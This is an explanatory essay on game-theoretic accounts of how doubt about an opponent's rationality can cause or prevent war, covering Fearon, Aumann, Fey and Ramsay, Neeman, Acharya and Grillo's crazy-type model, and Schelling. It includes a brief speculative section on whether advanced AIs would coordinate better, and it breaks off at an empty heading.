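# Uncertainty about whether a counterpart is rational as a cause of conflict

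## What it means to doubt that a counterpart is rational

Economists and students of international relations have long asked why parties fight when both would do better to settle, since sensible parties ought not to fight in that case. One proposed answer is uncertainty about whether a counterpart is rational. On this account, both sides may be sensible, but neither can rule out that the other is not, and each acts on that suspicion.

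The political scientist Fearon (1995) gives the standard statement of the puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Because war destroys resources, both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division the war produced. In Fearon's example, two parties can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking it all. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = $30 to each side. Together they expect $60 from fighting and $100 from settling, and the $40 difference leaves room for a deal. Any split that gives each side more than $30, from 31–69 to 69–31, is better for both than fighting.

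The argument holds even when one side is stronger. Let A win with probability p, and let the costs of war to A and B, as shares of the prize, be a and b. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than p + b. As long as war costs something, there is a range of deals between these two figures that both sides prefer to war. Greater strength shifts this range but does not eliminate it. Fearon has to assume that both sides know there is one true probability of victory, that neither side has a taste for gambling, and that the prize is divisible. Under these assumptions, he finds only two convincing reasons why rational states might fail to reach a deal. They may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. He treats irrational leaders as a separate explanation of war and sets it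 aside. Doubt about rationality falls between the rational and irrational explanations, because the parties are rational but fight because they are unsure that Fearon's reasoning applies to the other side.

### Rationality, types and beliefs

"Rational" has a narrow meaning in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines a player as rational if it chooses the act with the highest expected payoff given what it knows. A player with extreme aims or inaccurate information can still be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who regards other people's acts, like natural disasters, as simply facts about an uncertain world. Beliefs about other people's rationality matter because they help to predict those acts, so doubting that a counterpart is rational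 means, first of all, distrusting a prediction of what it will do.

In the late 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi developed what is now the usual way to model such doubts. He treated uncertainty about a player as uncertainty about which of several possible types that player is, each with its own payoffs and beliefs. Theorists normally assume that every type chooses optimally, so no player doubts that another is rational. This is a convention that Harsanyi's formalism does not require, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Without it, a model can include both a rational type, which does what best serves its aims given its beliefs about the others, and a crazy type, which acts aggressively whether or not that serves its aims. Economists often prefer a more neutral label for the crazy type. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Effects Under Interdependent Values*, contrasts a strategic type,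 who maximizes his payoff, with "commitment types", who mechanically repeat one action. In bargaining models, the crazy type is called "obstinate" or "behavioral".

Suppose B initially believes there is a 1 percent chance that A is crazy, which is B's prior. Suppose also that the crazy type always attacks and the rational type attacks one time in ten. Out of 1,000 opponents like A, 10 are crazy and all 10 attack, while 990 are rational and 99 of them attack. If A attacks, B's belief that A is crazy therefore rises to 10 in 109, or about 9 percent, which is B's posterior. Bayes' rule is this same calculation, dividing the crazy attackers by all the attackers.

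How much an attack changes B's belief depends on how often rational opponents attack. If they never attacked, one attack would make B certain that A is crazy. If they always attacked, B's estimate would stay at 1 percent. A's reputation, in the technical sense, is the posterior, B's updated probability that A is crazy. A rational A can raise it by mimicking the crazy type, but the more often rational players do this, the weaker the evidence each attack gives that A is crazy.

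A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it, and common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The difference changes what people can work out, as an old example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each sees the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and says he will ring a bell until anyone who is messy has wiped her face. Both already knew that someone was messy, but the announcement makes it common knowledge, and without it neither could work out that she is messy herself. When neither moves at the first ring, each infers that her own face is messy, because the other would have wiped hers if she had seen a clean face. Both reach for a napkin at the second ring.

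Knowledge of rationality comes in the same layers. A and B can both be rational, and each can know that the other is, while A remains unsure whether B knows that A is rational. This doubt matters because A's best move depends on what B will do, which depends on what B expects from A.

### Reasoning backward from the last move

Game theorists use backward induction to predict play in games where players take turns. They work out what a rational player would do at the last move, then assume that choice when working out the move before it.

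David Hume's two farmers are the classic two-move case. In the encyclopedia's version, Alan's corn ripens before Fiona's, and each needs the other's help to bring in a full harvest. Fiona decides first whether to help. If she helps Alan, he will already have his crop when hers ripens and will have nothing more to gain from her, so, being rational, he will stay at home. She foresees this and does not help him, he does not help her either, and both lose part of the harvest they would have saved by cooperating.

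The forecast depends entirely on what Fiona thinks Alan will do at the end. Suppose, for illustration, that she gets 3 if both help, 1 if neither does, and 0 if she helps and gets nothing back. If there is a chance q that Alan repays favors even when it no longer serves him, helping is worth 3q to her, so she should help when q is above one third. In this case, doubt about Alan's rationality benefits both farmers because Fiona suspects he may be irrationally generous. The same kind of doubt makes a dispute worse when one side suspects the other of irrational aggression.

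In a two-move game, the players need to know little about each other to work out how to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* point out that it is enough if both are rational and know the game, and Fiona, who moves first, knows this about Alan. He doesn't need to know whether she is rational. Longer games require more knowledge. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or pass. In one four-move version, each gets 1 if the first player stops immediately and 3 if both pass to the end. But whoever moves last does better by stopping, so the player before does better by stopping earlier, and so on back to the first move. To follow this reasoning all the way back, the first player has to know that the second knows he is rational, and that she knows he knows she is rational. Each additional move requires another layer of knowledge about what the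 other player knows.

Players must also decide what to believe when someone departs from the forecast. If the first player passes when the second was sure he would stop, she must revise her beliefs. He may have slipped, he may doubt her rationality, or he may not be rational himself. In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, the economist Binmore returns to his 1987 claim that rational players would not necessarily keep to backward induction after such a deviation. Theorists have given apparently contradictory answers about whether common knowledge of rationality guarantees the backward-induction outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answers differ because the theorists hold different views of how players change their beliefs after an unexpected move. Where everyone expects a rational opponent to keep the peace, an attack is such a move, and irrationality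 is one of the few explanations left for it.

### Four causes of conduct that looks irrational

In the $100 example, B offers an even split, and A refuses and attacks. By the figures above, A has given up $50 for something worth $30. At least four explanations fit this choice, and B may have no way to tell which is right.

A may have reasoned badly. If each side is certain of victory, each values war at 80, and no split of 100 gives both sides 80. Fearon, following Harsanyi, holds that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. On this view, overconfidence that isn't based on private information is an error, whether it comes from nationalist faith in one's own soldiers or from a military problem too complex for the analysts.

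Or A may reason well but have unusual preferences. Fearon's result does not cover states that enjoy fighting or leaders who like risk, whom he compares to compulsive gamblers (he allows that Hitler may have been one). Such a leader might value the whole prize at 100 but a share of 70 at only 10. War is still worth 30 to him, and B would rather fight than concede more than 70, so he fights without making any error in reasoning.

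A may instead have made a commitment it cannot reverse, perhaps by giving orders to a commander who is now out of reach or by building a system that retaliates automatically. The commitment could have been shrewd, since an opponent who learned of it in time would have had reason to give way. But by the time A refuses, its present interests no longer affect what it does.

And it may be that nobody decided on the attack at all. A subordinate misread an order, or a sensor failed.

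Most formal models combine the first three stories into a single crazy type. In *War with Crazy Types*, Acharya and Grillo (2015) explicitly use the type to represent both leaders whose biases make them neglect the costs of war and leaders who enjoy its benefits while others bear the costs. Leaders of the first kind are making a mistake, while those of the second have a coherent, if ugly, preference. The paper cites two works as possible foundations for the type, one on pride and wishful thinking and the other on leaders whom others believe to be incapable, by disposition, of committing to peace.

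There are two decent reasons for the merger. The first is that B's choice depends on what A will do next, and an opponent who always attacks and refuses anything below a fixed demand poses the same problem whatever his motive. The second is mathematical and concerns commitment types, players whose plan the modeler stipulates and whom economists often called "crazy". In *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games* (2016), Weinstein and Yildiz proved that any finitely repeated game with such types is strategically equivalent to a standard one in which the players are only uncertain about each other's payoffs in each round. The strategic analysis of these games is therefore the same whether a player cannot do otherwise or does not want to.

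The crazy type excludes rational opponents who attack by accident, because an accident does not predict what an opponent will do next. But accidents make it harder for B to tell from an attack which type it faces. In the earlier example of 990 rational opponents and 10 crazy ones, suppose rational opponents never attack on purpose but attack by accident 1% of the time. About 10 rational opponents then attack, as do the 10 crazy ones, so an attack is about equally likely to have come from either type.

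Merging these cases into one crazy type mainly hides what B could do about each. An overconfident A may change course when it sees better evidence or loses the first battle. An A with unusual preferences will not, but it responds to incentives if B finds out what it values. An A that has tied its hands responds to neither evidence nor incentives, and B's best chance to influence it came before the commitment. A crazy type with a fixed plan doesn't respond to them either. If a model with such a type predicts that A will hold out to the end, the prediction is reasonable for an A that has tied its hands but doubtful for one that has only misjudged its army.

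### Doubt about rationality and doubt about strength

Most work on bargaining before a war concerns uncertainty about how strong the opponent is or how much war would harm it, rather than whether it is rational. Acharya and Grillo contrast their own work with models in which the opponent may be "tough" or "lenient", but even a tough opponent is strategic and accepts any offer larger than what it could hope to get by refusing.

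In the example, if war costs A only 5, fighting is worth 45 to A, and A will accept 46. If war costs A the usual 20 but A wins seven times in ten, fighting is worth 50, and A will accept 51. B may not know whether it faces one of these opponents or the ordinary one, who would accept 31. A low offer therefore risks war, but all three would accept 51, and the 49 that B keeps is more than it can expect from fighting any of them. Now suppose A is a crazy type that insists on 65. It will reject 51 and every other offer below 65, although fighting is worth only 30 to it, and B learns nothing about A's army or budget from the refusal.

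The two doubts are harder to separate in logic than in arithmetic. In the spirit of Weinstein and Yildiz, one could describe the insistent A as a rational player who considers any share under 65 an insult worse than war. The two doubts then differ in the range of motives that B takes seriously. Someone who doubts only an opponent's strength or costs still assumes that a material advantage will persuade it, while someone who doubts its rationality no longer does.

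This doubt raises two disputed questions. The first is whether it leads rational agents to fight when each would settle if it were sure the other was rational. Acharya and Grillo hold that even a small chance of a crazy opponent can be enough. The second is whether a rational party gains by feigning irrationality, as the "madman theory" associated with Richard Nixon claims.

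## The view that agents who know each other to be rational do not fight

Some theorists hold that rational agents would never fight if each were sure that the other was rational. They compare war to a bet. Two people who bet against each other on a horse race both expect to win, and one of them is wrong. A bettor who thinks the other is rational should therefore ask what the other knows that he doesn't. War is a worse bet because it leaves the two sides with less in total than they had before, so rational agents have even more reason to refuse it.

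### War as a bet that sensible sides refuse

The mathematics comes from the economist Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that two rational people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree" if their rationality and current estimates are common knowledge. Their estimates must be equal, even if they are based on different evidence. Patty and Weber applied this idea to war in a 2001 working paper, *Agreeing to Fight*, and made the same central claim in the version published in 2006.

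Their theorem has four conditions. War must be inefficient, meaning everyone knows beforehand that the two sides' combined payoff will be lower after a war than without one. Both sides must be rational and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their rationality must be common knowledge. Finally, war must require the consent of both sides, so either can prevent it by deferring.

Suppose war happens in equilibrium, where each side's plan is the best reply to the other's. Either side could have had peace by deferring, so each must expect at least as much from war as from peace. Their expected payoffs from war therefore add up to at least the total payoff from peace. But war is inefficient, so the total from war is smaller, and at least one side would have done better to defer.

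This addition is valid only if both sides use the same probabilities. If each is sure of winning, their expectations can add up to more than there is to win, and the contradiction disappears. Common knowledge of rationality is supposed to rule this out, because each side treats the other's willingness to fight as evidence of what the other knows and revises its own estimate until at least one declines. This also requires both sides to start from the same prior, which Patty and Weber mention when they explain Aumann's result but do not list among their four conditions.

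In Patty and Weber's account, war happens only when each leader believes that the opponent is both weaker and irrational. They offer this as one explanation of the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies rarely fight each other. They argue that democracies decide in large groups, which reason better than individuals. They cite a 1982 survey of 139 studies in which groups did better than their average member, though not quite as well as their best. They also cite the political scientist John Owen, who found that countries with some claim to be democracies had fought when most citizens of one did not see the other as democratic. Patty and Weber treat this as a failure of common knowledge, in which a country goes to war because it underestimates how well its opponent reasons.

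The evidence for this last step is weak. Groups solving puzzles in a laboratory are very different from a cabinet in a crisis, and dictators have advisers too. Owen's cases fit equally well with the idea that democracies trust each other's values, and Patty and Weber accept that shared norms and institutions are part of the explanation.

### How optimism unravels

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, use a dice game to show how reasoning would lead two confident sides not to fight. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher roll wins 1, the lower loses 1, and each player pays a small fee whoever wins. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything.

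Against a random roll, a 4 or more is worth playing, because it beats more of the six possible rolls than it loses to. But Bob reasons the same way, so if he agrees to play, he has at least a 4. Alice's 4 can then only tie or lose, so she should decline with it. So should Bob, which leaves only 5s and 6s, and a 5 can only tie or lose against those. A player with a 6 would then meet only other 6s, tie every time and lose the fee. So nobody plays, whatever they roll.

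Each step requires another level of knowledge about the other player. Alice will decline with a 4 only if she expects Bob to decline with a low roll. She will decline with a 6 only if she trusts him to decline with a 5, which he would do only if he trusted her to decline with a 4.

The general proof follows the same logic. Suppose A would win a war with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. A settlement would give A a share r and B a share 1 − r, while war would inflict losses of a on A and b on B. These figures can all depend on facts that only one side knows, such as the quality of its troops or the promises of its allies. War breaks out only if both sides stand firm, and because war is a public event, both know when this has happened. On average over all the situations in which both stand firm, A must expect p to be at least r + a, or it would have settled, and B must expect 1 −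 p to be at least 1 − r + b. Adding the two gives 1 ≥ 1 + a + b, which is impossible if war causes any losses, so the two sides never both stand firm.

Fey and Ramsay find that the result holds despite some errors of judgment. In their model, leaders who ignore unwelcome news or fail to notice what the absence of a warning implies still don't fight, as long as they never rule out the truth and their errors follow a certain regular pattern. Leaders who have different priors may fight. But all these leaders still choose what is best given their beliefs. The theorem doesn't cover the crazy type, who doesn't choose this way.

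### What else peace requires

Common knowledge of rationality is not enough by itself to prevent fighting. Suppose that in the $100 dispute two negotiators would split the money evenly, but a side that negotiates while the other stands firm would get nothing. If the other side negotiates, standing firm yields $100 instead of $50. If the other side also stands firm, it yields the $30 that fighting is worth instead of nothing. Standing firm is therefore better whatever the other side does, so both sides fight even though neither is uncertain about anything.

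Fey and Ramsay use an example of this kind to explain why they assume that the terms of a settlement do not depend on who asked for it. Patty and Weber need the same assumption because, in their proof, peace is a single outcome that either side can bring about. In a real crisis, the side that backs down first often gets worse terms.

The condition that both sides must consent to war is more controversial. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that Fey and Ramsay let one side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. In the model they defend, one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or goes to war. Suppose that war over the $100 costs each side $10, and that B's chance of winning is either three in four or one in four. B knows which, but A thinks the two equally likely. A strong B will accept $65 or more, and a weak one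 $15 or more. If A offers $65, it keeps $35 for certain. If it offers $15, it keeps $85 when B is weak and gets a war worth $15 when B is strong, an average of $50. So A makes the low offer, and half the time the two sides fight even though each knows the other to be rational.

Fey and Ramsay answer that if B refused A's offer, A would want to telephone B and offer more. Slantchev and Tarar find that if A could always do this, war would disappear, but B would get nothing for its strength. A could answer every threat of war with another round of talks, so it would never have to improve on the existing division. They conclude that such models produce peace by taking away B's power to attack.

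This is a good objection to the view in its general form, since an attacker rarely needs the other side's agreement to fight. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, later modeled the bargaining explicitly and concluded that optimism on both sides is at best a partial explanation of war. The earlier theorem still holds for a fight that either side could call off without being worse off.

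### The version for advanced AI

Some people expect advanced AI systems to come closer to these conditions than governments do. The forum post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* predicts that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans. For example, they might merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions, the numerical scores they would use to rank outcomes.

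Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, had earlier compared two AIs with two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has information the other lacks. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs than for companies.

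Others have argued in online discussions that AIs should fight less than people do if they are better at establishing common knowledge. Two agents who agreed on who would win a war and how much each would lose by fighting could find one of the deals that Fearon describes.

One reply is that agents also have to keep their bargains. Two sides with even chances in the $100 dispute could toss a coin for the money and save the $40 that fighting would cost them. But the loser could still attack unless something binds both sides to the result. AIs might also be better at enforcing agreements, but that is a separate claim from saying they would know each other to be rational.

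The argument also covers only part of what the AIs would need to know. Two AIs might agree exactly on the odds of victory while each remained unsure whether the other would act on them. For the theorems to apply, their rationality has to be common knowledge as well. Another forum post, *why should we expect ais to coordinate well*, questions the proposed ways of establishing that knowledge. AIs may have no explicit utility functions to merge, and reading each other's code may help them about as much as looking at each other's brain scans would help people. The post concludes that inspection would need much better interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. All of this is conjecture about systems that nobody has built, and the case for peace among them depends on how complete their knowledge of each other would have to be.

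### When rationality is only nearly common knowledge

Economists had studied this idea in markets. In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that if rational traders already hold an efficient mix of assets, private news alone gives them no reason to trade with each other. Buyers would take an offer to sell as a sign that the seller knows something bad. In *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade* (1996), Neeman asked what happens to this result when rationality is only nearly common knowledge.

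He replaced common knowledge with common p-belief. An event is common p-belief when everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. He also let each trader act against his own interest with some small probability. However small that probability, and however close p is to 1, he could construct cases in which two traders both expect to gain from the same bet, and it is common p-belief that both are rational and that the trade will take place.

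A bet only moves money from one person to the other, so two traders who always act sensibly cannot both gain from it on average. But each can expect to gain if the other occasionally makes a costly mistake. Neeman imagines a trader who oversleeps and leaves his computer set to sell at any price, giving the buyer a bargain. Since the stakes can be as high as the traders like, a rare but huge bargain can make up for losses against traders who are awake. According to Neeman, traders may bet even if nobody oversleeps, as long as some suspect that others may suspect that others may suspect that someone has.

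The dice game shows how such a doubt can lead rational players to fight each other. Suppose that the fee is 0.01 and that each player thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the other is naive and plays any roll of 4 or more. Out of 600 players like Bob, 6 are naive, and 3 of those agree to play, one each with a 4, a 5 and a 6. The other 594 are rational, and 99 of them roll a 6. If Alice has a 6 and plays everyone who agrees, she beats two naive players and ties with the other 100. She wins 2 and pays 1.02 in fees, so she should play, and a rational Bob with a 6 should play for the same reason. Of her 102 contests, 99 are against rational opponents, and in all 99 both players pay the fee and are certain to tie.

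This can happen even though war is public. Neeman distinguishes a trade that two people conclude with a handshake, which makes it common knowledge, from one in which each sends an order to a middleman without knowing whether it will be matched. War is more like the handshake, because both sides can see that they are about to fight. But a handshake makes only the deal common knowledge, and leaves the two people's rationality in doubt. Alice would still play after hearing Bob agree, because her calculation already counts only the players who agree.

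The costs of war matter more. Neeman can raise the stakes of a bet until it is worth making however rarely the other side makes a mistake, while a war has a limited prize and destroys part of it. If the fee in the dice game is 0.05, Alice's 2 wins cover the fees for only 40 contests. Playing is then profitable only if no more than 37 of the 99 rational players with a 6 take part, so the same doubt leads to fewer fights. Neeman also finds that, for any fixed pattern of private information, the trades disappear once p is close enough to 1.

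Neeman's theorem on trade shows that a proof of peace that assumes complete knowledge of rationality may fail when that knowledge is only nearly complete. The theorem doesn't prove that fear of an irrational opponent leads to war, because its traders hope to profit from someone else's irrationality, while a country facing a possible crazy type is afraid of what that type will do.

### After a move that no rational player would make

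In Neeman's model, the doubt about rationality exists before anyone acts. Game theorists disagree about whether it can also arise during play between agents who began without it. A short game from Acharya and Grillo shows why this matters for war. A chooses between peace and attack. If A attacks, B can surrender or retaliate, and if B retaliates, A can accept an armistice or wage total war. A likes B's surrender best, then peace, then an armistice, and total war least. B likes peace best, then an armistice, then surrender, and total war least. By backward induction, A would accept an armistice if B retaliated, so B would retaliate if attacked, and A does better to keep the peace.

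In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995), Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in every game where players take turns, see every move and are never indifferent between two outcomes. His definition of rationality covers every point at which a player might have to move, including points the game never reaches. B must therefore have a sensible plan for responding to an attack that never comes, and makes it knowing that A would accept an armistice.

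Binmore and the economist Philip Reny object that B may have no reason to go on believing that A is rational once A has attacked. If common knowledge of rationality guarantees peace, an attack shows that something B took for granted was false. B may decide that A is irrational and might choose total war, in which case B should surrender. But surrender is what A wants most, so a rational A who foresees B's reaction has good reason to attack. Reny showed that in many games rationality cannot remain a common belief after certain moves. In Binmore's view, a rational player stays on the expected path because of what he thinks would happen if he left it. A theorist who predicts that he will stay must therefore explain what the other players would believe if he left.

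Aumann replied that his theorem concerns what the players know when the game begins. If their rationality is common knowledge at that point, A does not attack, so nobody has to interpret an attack. If A does attack, their rationality was not common knowledge, and the theorem doesn't apply. Aumann also accepted that people rarely meet this ideal condition in practice, and that the backward-induction choice can be unwise when they don't.

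This reply preserves the theorem but offers little help to a government under attack. A holds back because it expects B to retaliate, and B would retaliate only if it still trusted A to stop at an armistice. Aumann's condition includes that trust, but Reny and Binmore are right that B needs some reason to keep it after A has just done what a rational A would not do. Even two agents who start with no doubts may have to consider what an unexpected attack would make the other believe.

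The view therefore shows that peace follows under an idealized condition, common knowledge of rationality, in disputes that either side can settle without loss to itself. It does not explain how agents reach that condition. Patty and Weber suggest that honest news media, long diplomatic relations and cultural ties help countries understand each other's decisions, but such ties and institutions can make each side more confident without making rationality common knowledge. The cook's announcement in the barbecue story worked because both diners believed him. A country that announces its own rationality gives its opponent little reason to believe it, since a crazy type could make the same announcement.

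## The view that a small doubt is enough for war

Acharya and Grillo argue that even a small doubt about whether one side is crazy is dangerous, because a rational side can pretend to be crazy. It may do so to make its opponent surrender, but the opponent then has a reason to call the bluff. In other models, a small doubt leads to conflict without any pretense, because each side arms or strikes for fear that the other will.

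### One possible crazy type

The argument is easiest to follow in Acharya and Grillo's short game, which underlies the dispute over how B should interpret an unexpected attack. The following payoffs fit the paper's description.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 3 |
| A attacks, B surrenders | 3 | 1 |
| A attacks, B retaliates, armistice | 3 − w | w |
| A attacks, B retaliates, total war | 0 | 0 |

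The attack and the retaliation each destroy one unit of the original five, and total war destroys the other three. The number w lies between 1 and 3 and measures B's strength, since a stronger B gets more from an armistice.

If both sides are sure the other is rational, A keeps the peace. Now suppose B thinks A is rational with probability p and otherwise crazy. The crazy type always attacks and always answers retaliation with total war. A is sure B is rational, and both sides know all of this, including p.

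A rational A cannot always keep the peace in equilibrium. If it did, only crazy types would attack, so B would surrender whenever it was attacked, to avoid total war. A rational A could then get a payoff of 3 by attacking, rather than 2 from keeping the peace.

A cannot always attack either. If it did, B's belief would stay at p after an attack. When p is above 1/w, B does better to retaliate and count on an armistice, so A would end up with 3 − w, less than the 2 it gets from peace.

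In equilibrium, a rational A sometimes attacks and B sometimes retaliates. Each must be indifferent between its two moves, because a player who preferred one would always choose it.

A's payoffs determine how often B retaliates. If B retaliates with probability r, an attack is worth 3(1 − r) + (3 − w)r to A, or 3 − wr. Peace is worth 2 to A, so attack and peace are worth the same when r = 1/w.

B's payoffs determine how often A attacks. B gets a payoff of 1 if it surrenders. If it retaliates, it gets w against a rational A and 0 against a crazy one. B is therefore indifferent between surrendering and retaliating when it believes, after an attack, that A is rational with probability 1/w. If a rational A attacks with probability α, then by Bayes' rule that probability is αp/(αp + 1 − p). Setting this equal to 1/w gives α = (1 − p)/[p(w − 1)].

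These probabilities make sense even if leaders don't choose at random. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that such an equilibrium can describe players who each have a definite preference, based on small private differences in what they value. Their opponents see only how often such players attack.

### From a 1 percent doubt to a 10 percent chance of war

Acharya and Grillo set w at 1.1 and the chance that A is crazy at 1 percent. Of 1,000 countries in A's position, 10 are crazy, and all 10 attack. About 100 of the 990 rational ones attack too. B retaliates against 10 in every 11 attackers, so there are 100 wars. In about 91 of them A is rational and stops at an armistice, and the other 9 end in total war. War therefore occurs about 10 percent of the time, and nine in ten wars are between rational countries that would both have been better off at peace.

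The general formula follows from the two probabilities. Attacks by both types together occur with probability (1 − p) + pα, which equals (1 − p)w/(w − 1). B retaliates against a share 1/w of them, so the probability of war is (1 − p)/(w − 1). (The formula printed in the paper gives a slightly higher figure because it does not multiply α by p.)

The game thus multiplies the doubt by 1/(w − 1), which is ten in this example because w is close to 1. B gets 1 from surrender and only 1.1 from an armistice, so it retaliates only if it is at least 91 percent sure that A is rational. Rational attackers can outnumber crazy ones ten to one before B is that sure. If w is 2, B needs to be only 50 percent sure, and the same 1 percent doubt leads to war 1 percent of the time. If w is 2.5, war is rarer than crazy opponents. A small doubt is therefore enough for frequent war only when B has little to gain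 from retaliating against a rational attacker.

More doubt can lead to less war. When w is 1.1, war becomes more frequent as the chance that A is crazy rises to 1 in 11, at which point a rational A always attacks. Above that chance, B surrenders to every attack, so there is no war. A then gets 3 instead of 2, at B's expense.

Below that level, A is indifferent between attacking and keeping the peace. It expects 2 either way, the same as if B had no doubts. Only B is worse off. With a 1 percent doubt, B expects 2.78 instead of the 3 it would get from certain peace.

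A could do better by attacking a little less often. If B knew that a rational A attacked just under 10 percent of the time, it would surrender to every attack, and A would get 3 each time. But A cannot commit to this restraint, because once B surrendered every time, A would want to attack every time.

### Doubt on both sides

In Acharya and Grillo's full model, either country, A or B, may be crazy, and the two can bargain. A moves first, and either attacks or keeps the peace. After an attack, B offers A a share of what is left. If A rejects the offer, B chooses between an armistice and total war.

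A crazy A always attacks, and it rejects any offer that gives it less than a fixed amount, which is more than it would get from peace. A crazy B always makes the same greedy offer, which is worse for A than an armistice, and wages total war if A rejects it. A rational B has three offers worth making. It can concede by meeting the crazy A's demand. It can also offer A what an armistice would give it, which a rational A accepts and a crazy A rejects, or mimic the crazy B by making the greedy offer.

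Both rational types can always avoid or end the fighting. A can keep the peace or accept an offer, and B can concede or settle for an armistice. Acharya and Grillo chose these rules to make war hard to produce, so that any war in the model would come from the doubt.

One of the two motives that determine how rational countries behave is reputation, the incentive to mimic the crazy type to get a better settlement. This motive also limits mimicking, because a country that mimics too often is no longer believed. In the short game, halving the chance that A is crazy halves the number of attacks by rational countries.

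The defense motive is the incentive to resist, at some risk of escalation, so that the other side mimics less often. In a numerical example from the paper, peace is worth 0.55 to A, a concession 0.555 and the greedy offer 0.45. A concession is worth so little more than peace that A stops attacking if it expects the greedy offer more than 4.8 percent of the time. If 4 percent of countries like B are crazy, they make most of the greedy offers needed to deter A, and rational ones add only 0.8 percentage points. If 1 percent are crazy, rational ones must add 3.8 points. Over this range, a rational B has to act crazy more often when others are more confident that it is rational.

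The balance between the two motives depends on how much each side doubts the other. The model has five cases, shown here with the thresholds from the same example.

| Chance that A is crazy | Chance that B is crazy | Rational A | Rational B, if attacked | Does A gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Above 4.8% | Keeps the peace | Concedes | No |
| Above 23% | Below 4.8% | Always attacks | Concedes | Yes |
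| Below 23% | 0.83% to 4.8% | Sometimes attacks and accepts any offer B makes | Concedes or makes the greedy offer | No |
| 2.8% to 23% | Below 0.83% | Always attacks and sometimes rejects the greedy offer | Concedes or makes the greedy offer | Yes |
| Below 2.8% | Below 0.83% | Sometimes attacks and sometimes rejects the greedy offer | Makes any of the three offers | No |

When both doubts are small, a rational A sometimes mimics an irrational one by attacking but, as in the short game, expects the same payoff as from peace. In older economic models of reputation, by contrast, a player who can build a reputation profits from doing so.

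Mimicking a crazy type benefits a rational A when A is likely enough to be crazy and B is very likely to be rational. A no longer has to limit its attacks to stay believable, and B concedes often enough to make them worthwhile. A rational A does not mimic when B is too likely to be crazy, because it would probably face the greedy offer and the threat of total war. B always expects less than it would get if peace were certain.

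A attacks at least as often when it is militarily stronger as when it is weaker. B may become more or less likely to resist, because fighting a stronger A is less attractive, but A's greater readiness to attack also gives B more reason to resist.

Acharya and Grillo report that when each side is 99 percent sure the other is rational, about 75 percent of the wars in their example are between rational types. They count a war whenever A rejects B's offer. The share is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. At exactly 99 percent, the paper's thresholds put the example in the third row of the table, where a rational A accepts even the greedy offer, so two rational types never go to war. If the chance that B is crazy is just under 0.83 percent, the last row applies and the share is about 73 percent. At 0.5 percent it drops to about 40 percent, because B more often makes the middle offer,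 which a crazy A rejects. The paper's formula for the share omits the wars that follow when a crazy A rejects the middle offer.

Small doubts in this example also cause many attacks but few longer wars. Just below the 0.83 percent threshold, A attacks in about 36 percent of disputes, but B concedes about 95 percent of the time, and A rejects an offer in only about 0.4 percent of disputes. Each attack still destroys about a tenth of what the two countries would have had in peace.

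### Fear without pretense

Doubt can also lead to conflict when neither side wants to seem crazy. During the Cold War, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small chance of attack could grow because each side fears what the other fears. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either thought gives him a reason to shoot first.

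In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) tests this idea with a simple model. Each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 0.5 and the victim loses 0.5. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it should not, whether from irrationality, a hidden taste for war or an accident.

Suppose this probability is 20 percent. A side that attacks gets 0.5 if the other holds back and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.4. A side that holds back gets 1 if the other does too and loses 0.5 if the other attacks, an average of 0.7. Each side therefore holds back, and each can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so the chance of attack stays at 20 percent.

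Once the probability passes one half, a side facing such an opponent does better to attack first, and the opponent, knowing this, attacks too. In general, the threshold is 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack and peace is worth 1. Schelling finds that fear of the other side's fear adds nothing below this threshold and makes an attack certain above it. A 1 percent doubt would be enough only if a surprise attack were worth at least 0.99, almost as much as peace.

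A country can therefore benefit from being less able to surprise its opponent. Schelling suggests that it might even gain by improving the opponent's warning system, just as one business partner might buy the other a padlock for their shared vault.

He does find one way for fear to grow gradually between rational sides. A warning system can miss a real attack, or it can mistake a seagull for a bomber and trigger a launch. Requiring less evidence before a launch makes the first error rarer and the second more common. A side that grows more afraid of attack may accept more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to its opponent, which may then do the same. Depending on the numbers involved, the process either stabilizes or runs out of control.

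Even if it settles, both sides run a greater risk than they need to. If they were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to use identical warning systems, both would prefer to have none. Such a bargain would be hard to enforce because neither side can easily see how much evidence the other will require in an emergency.

### How fear spreads

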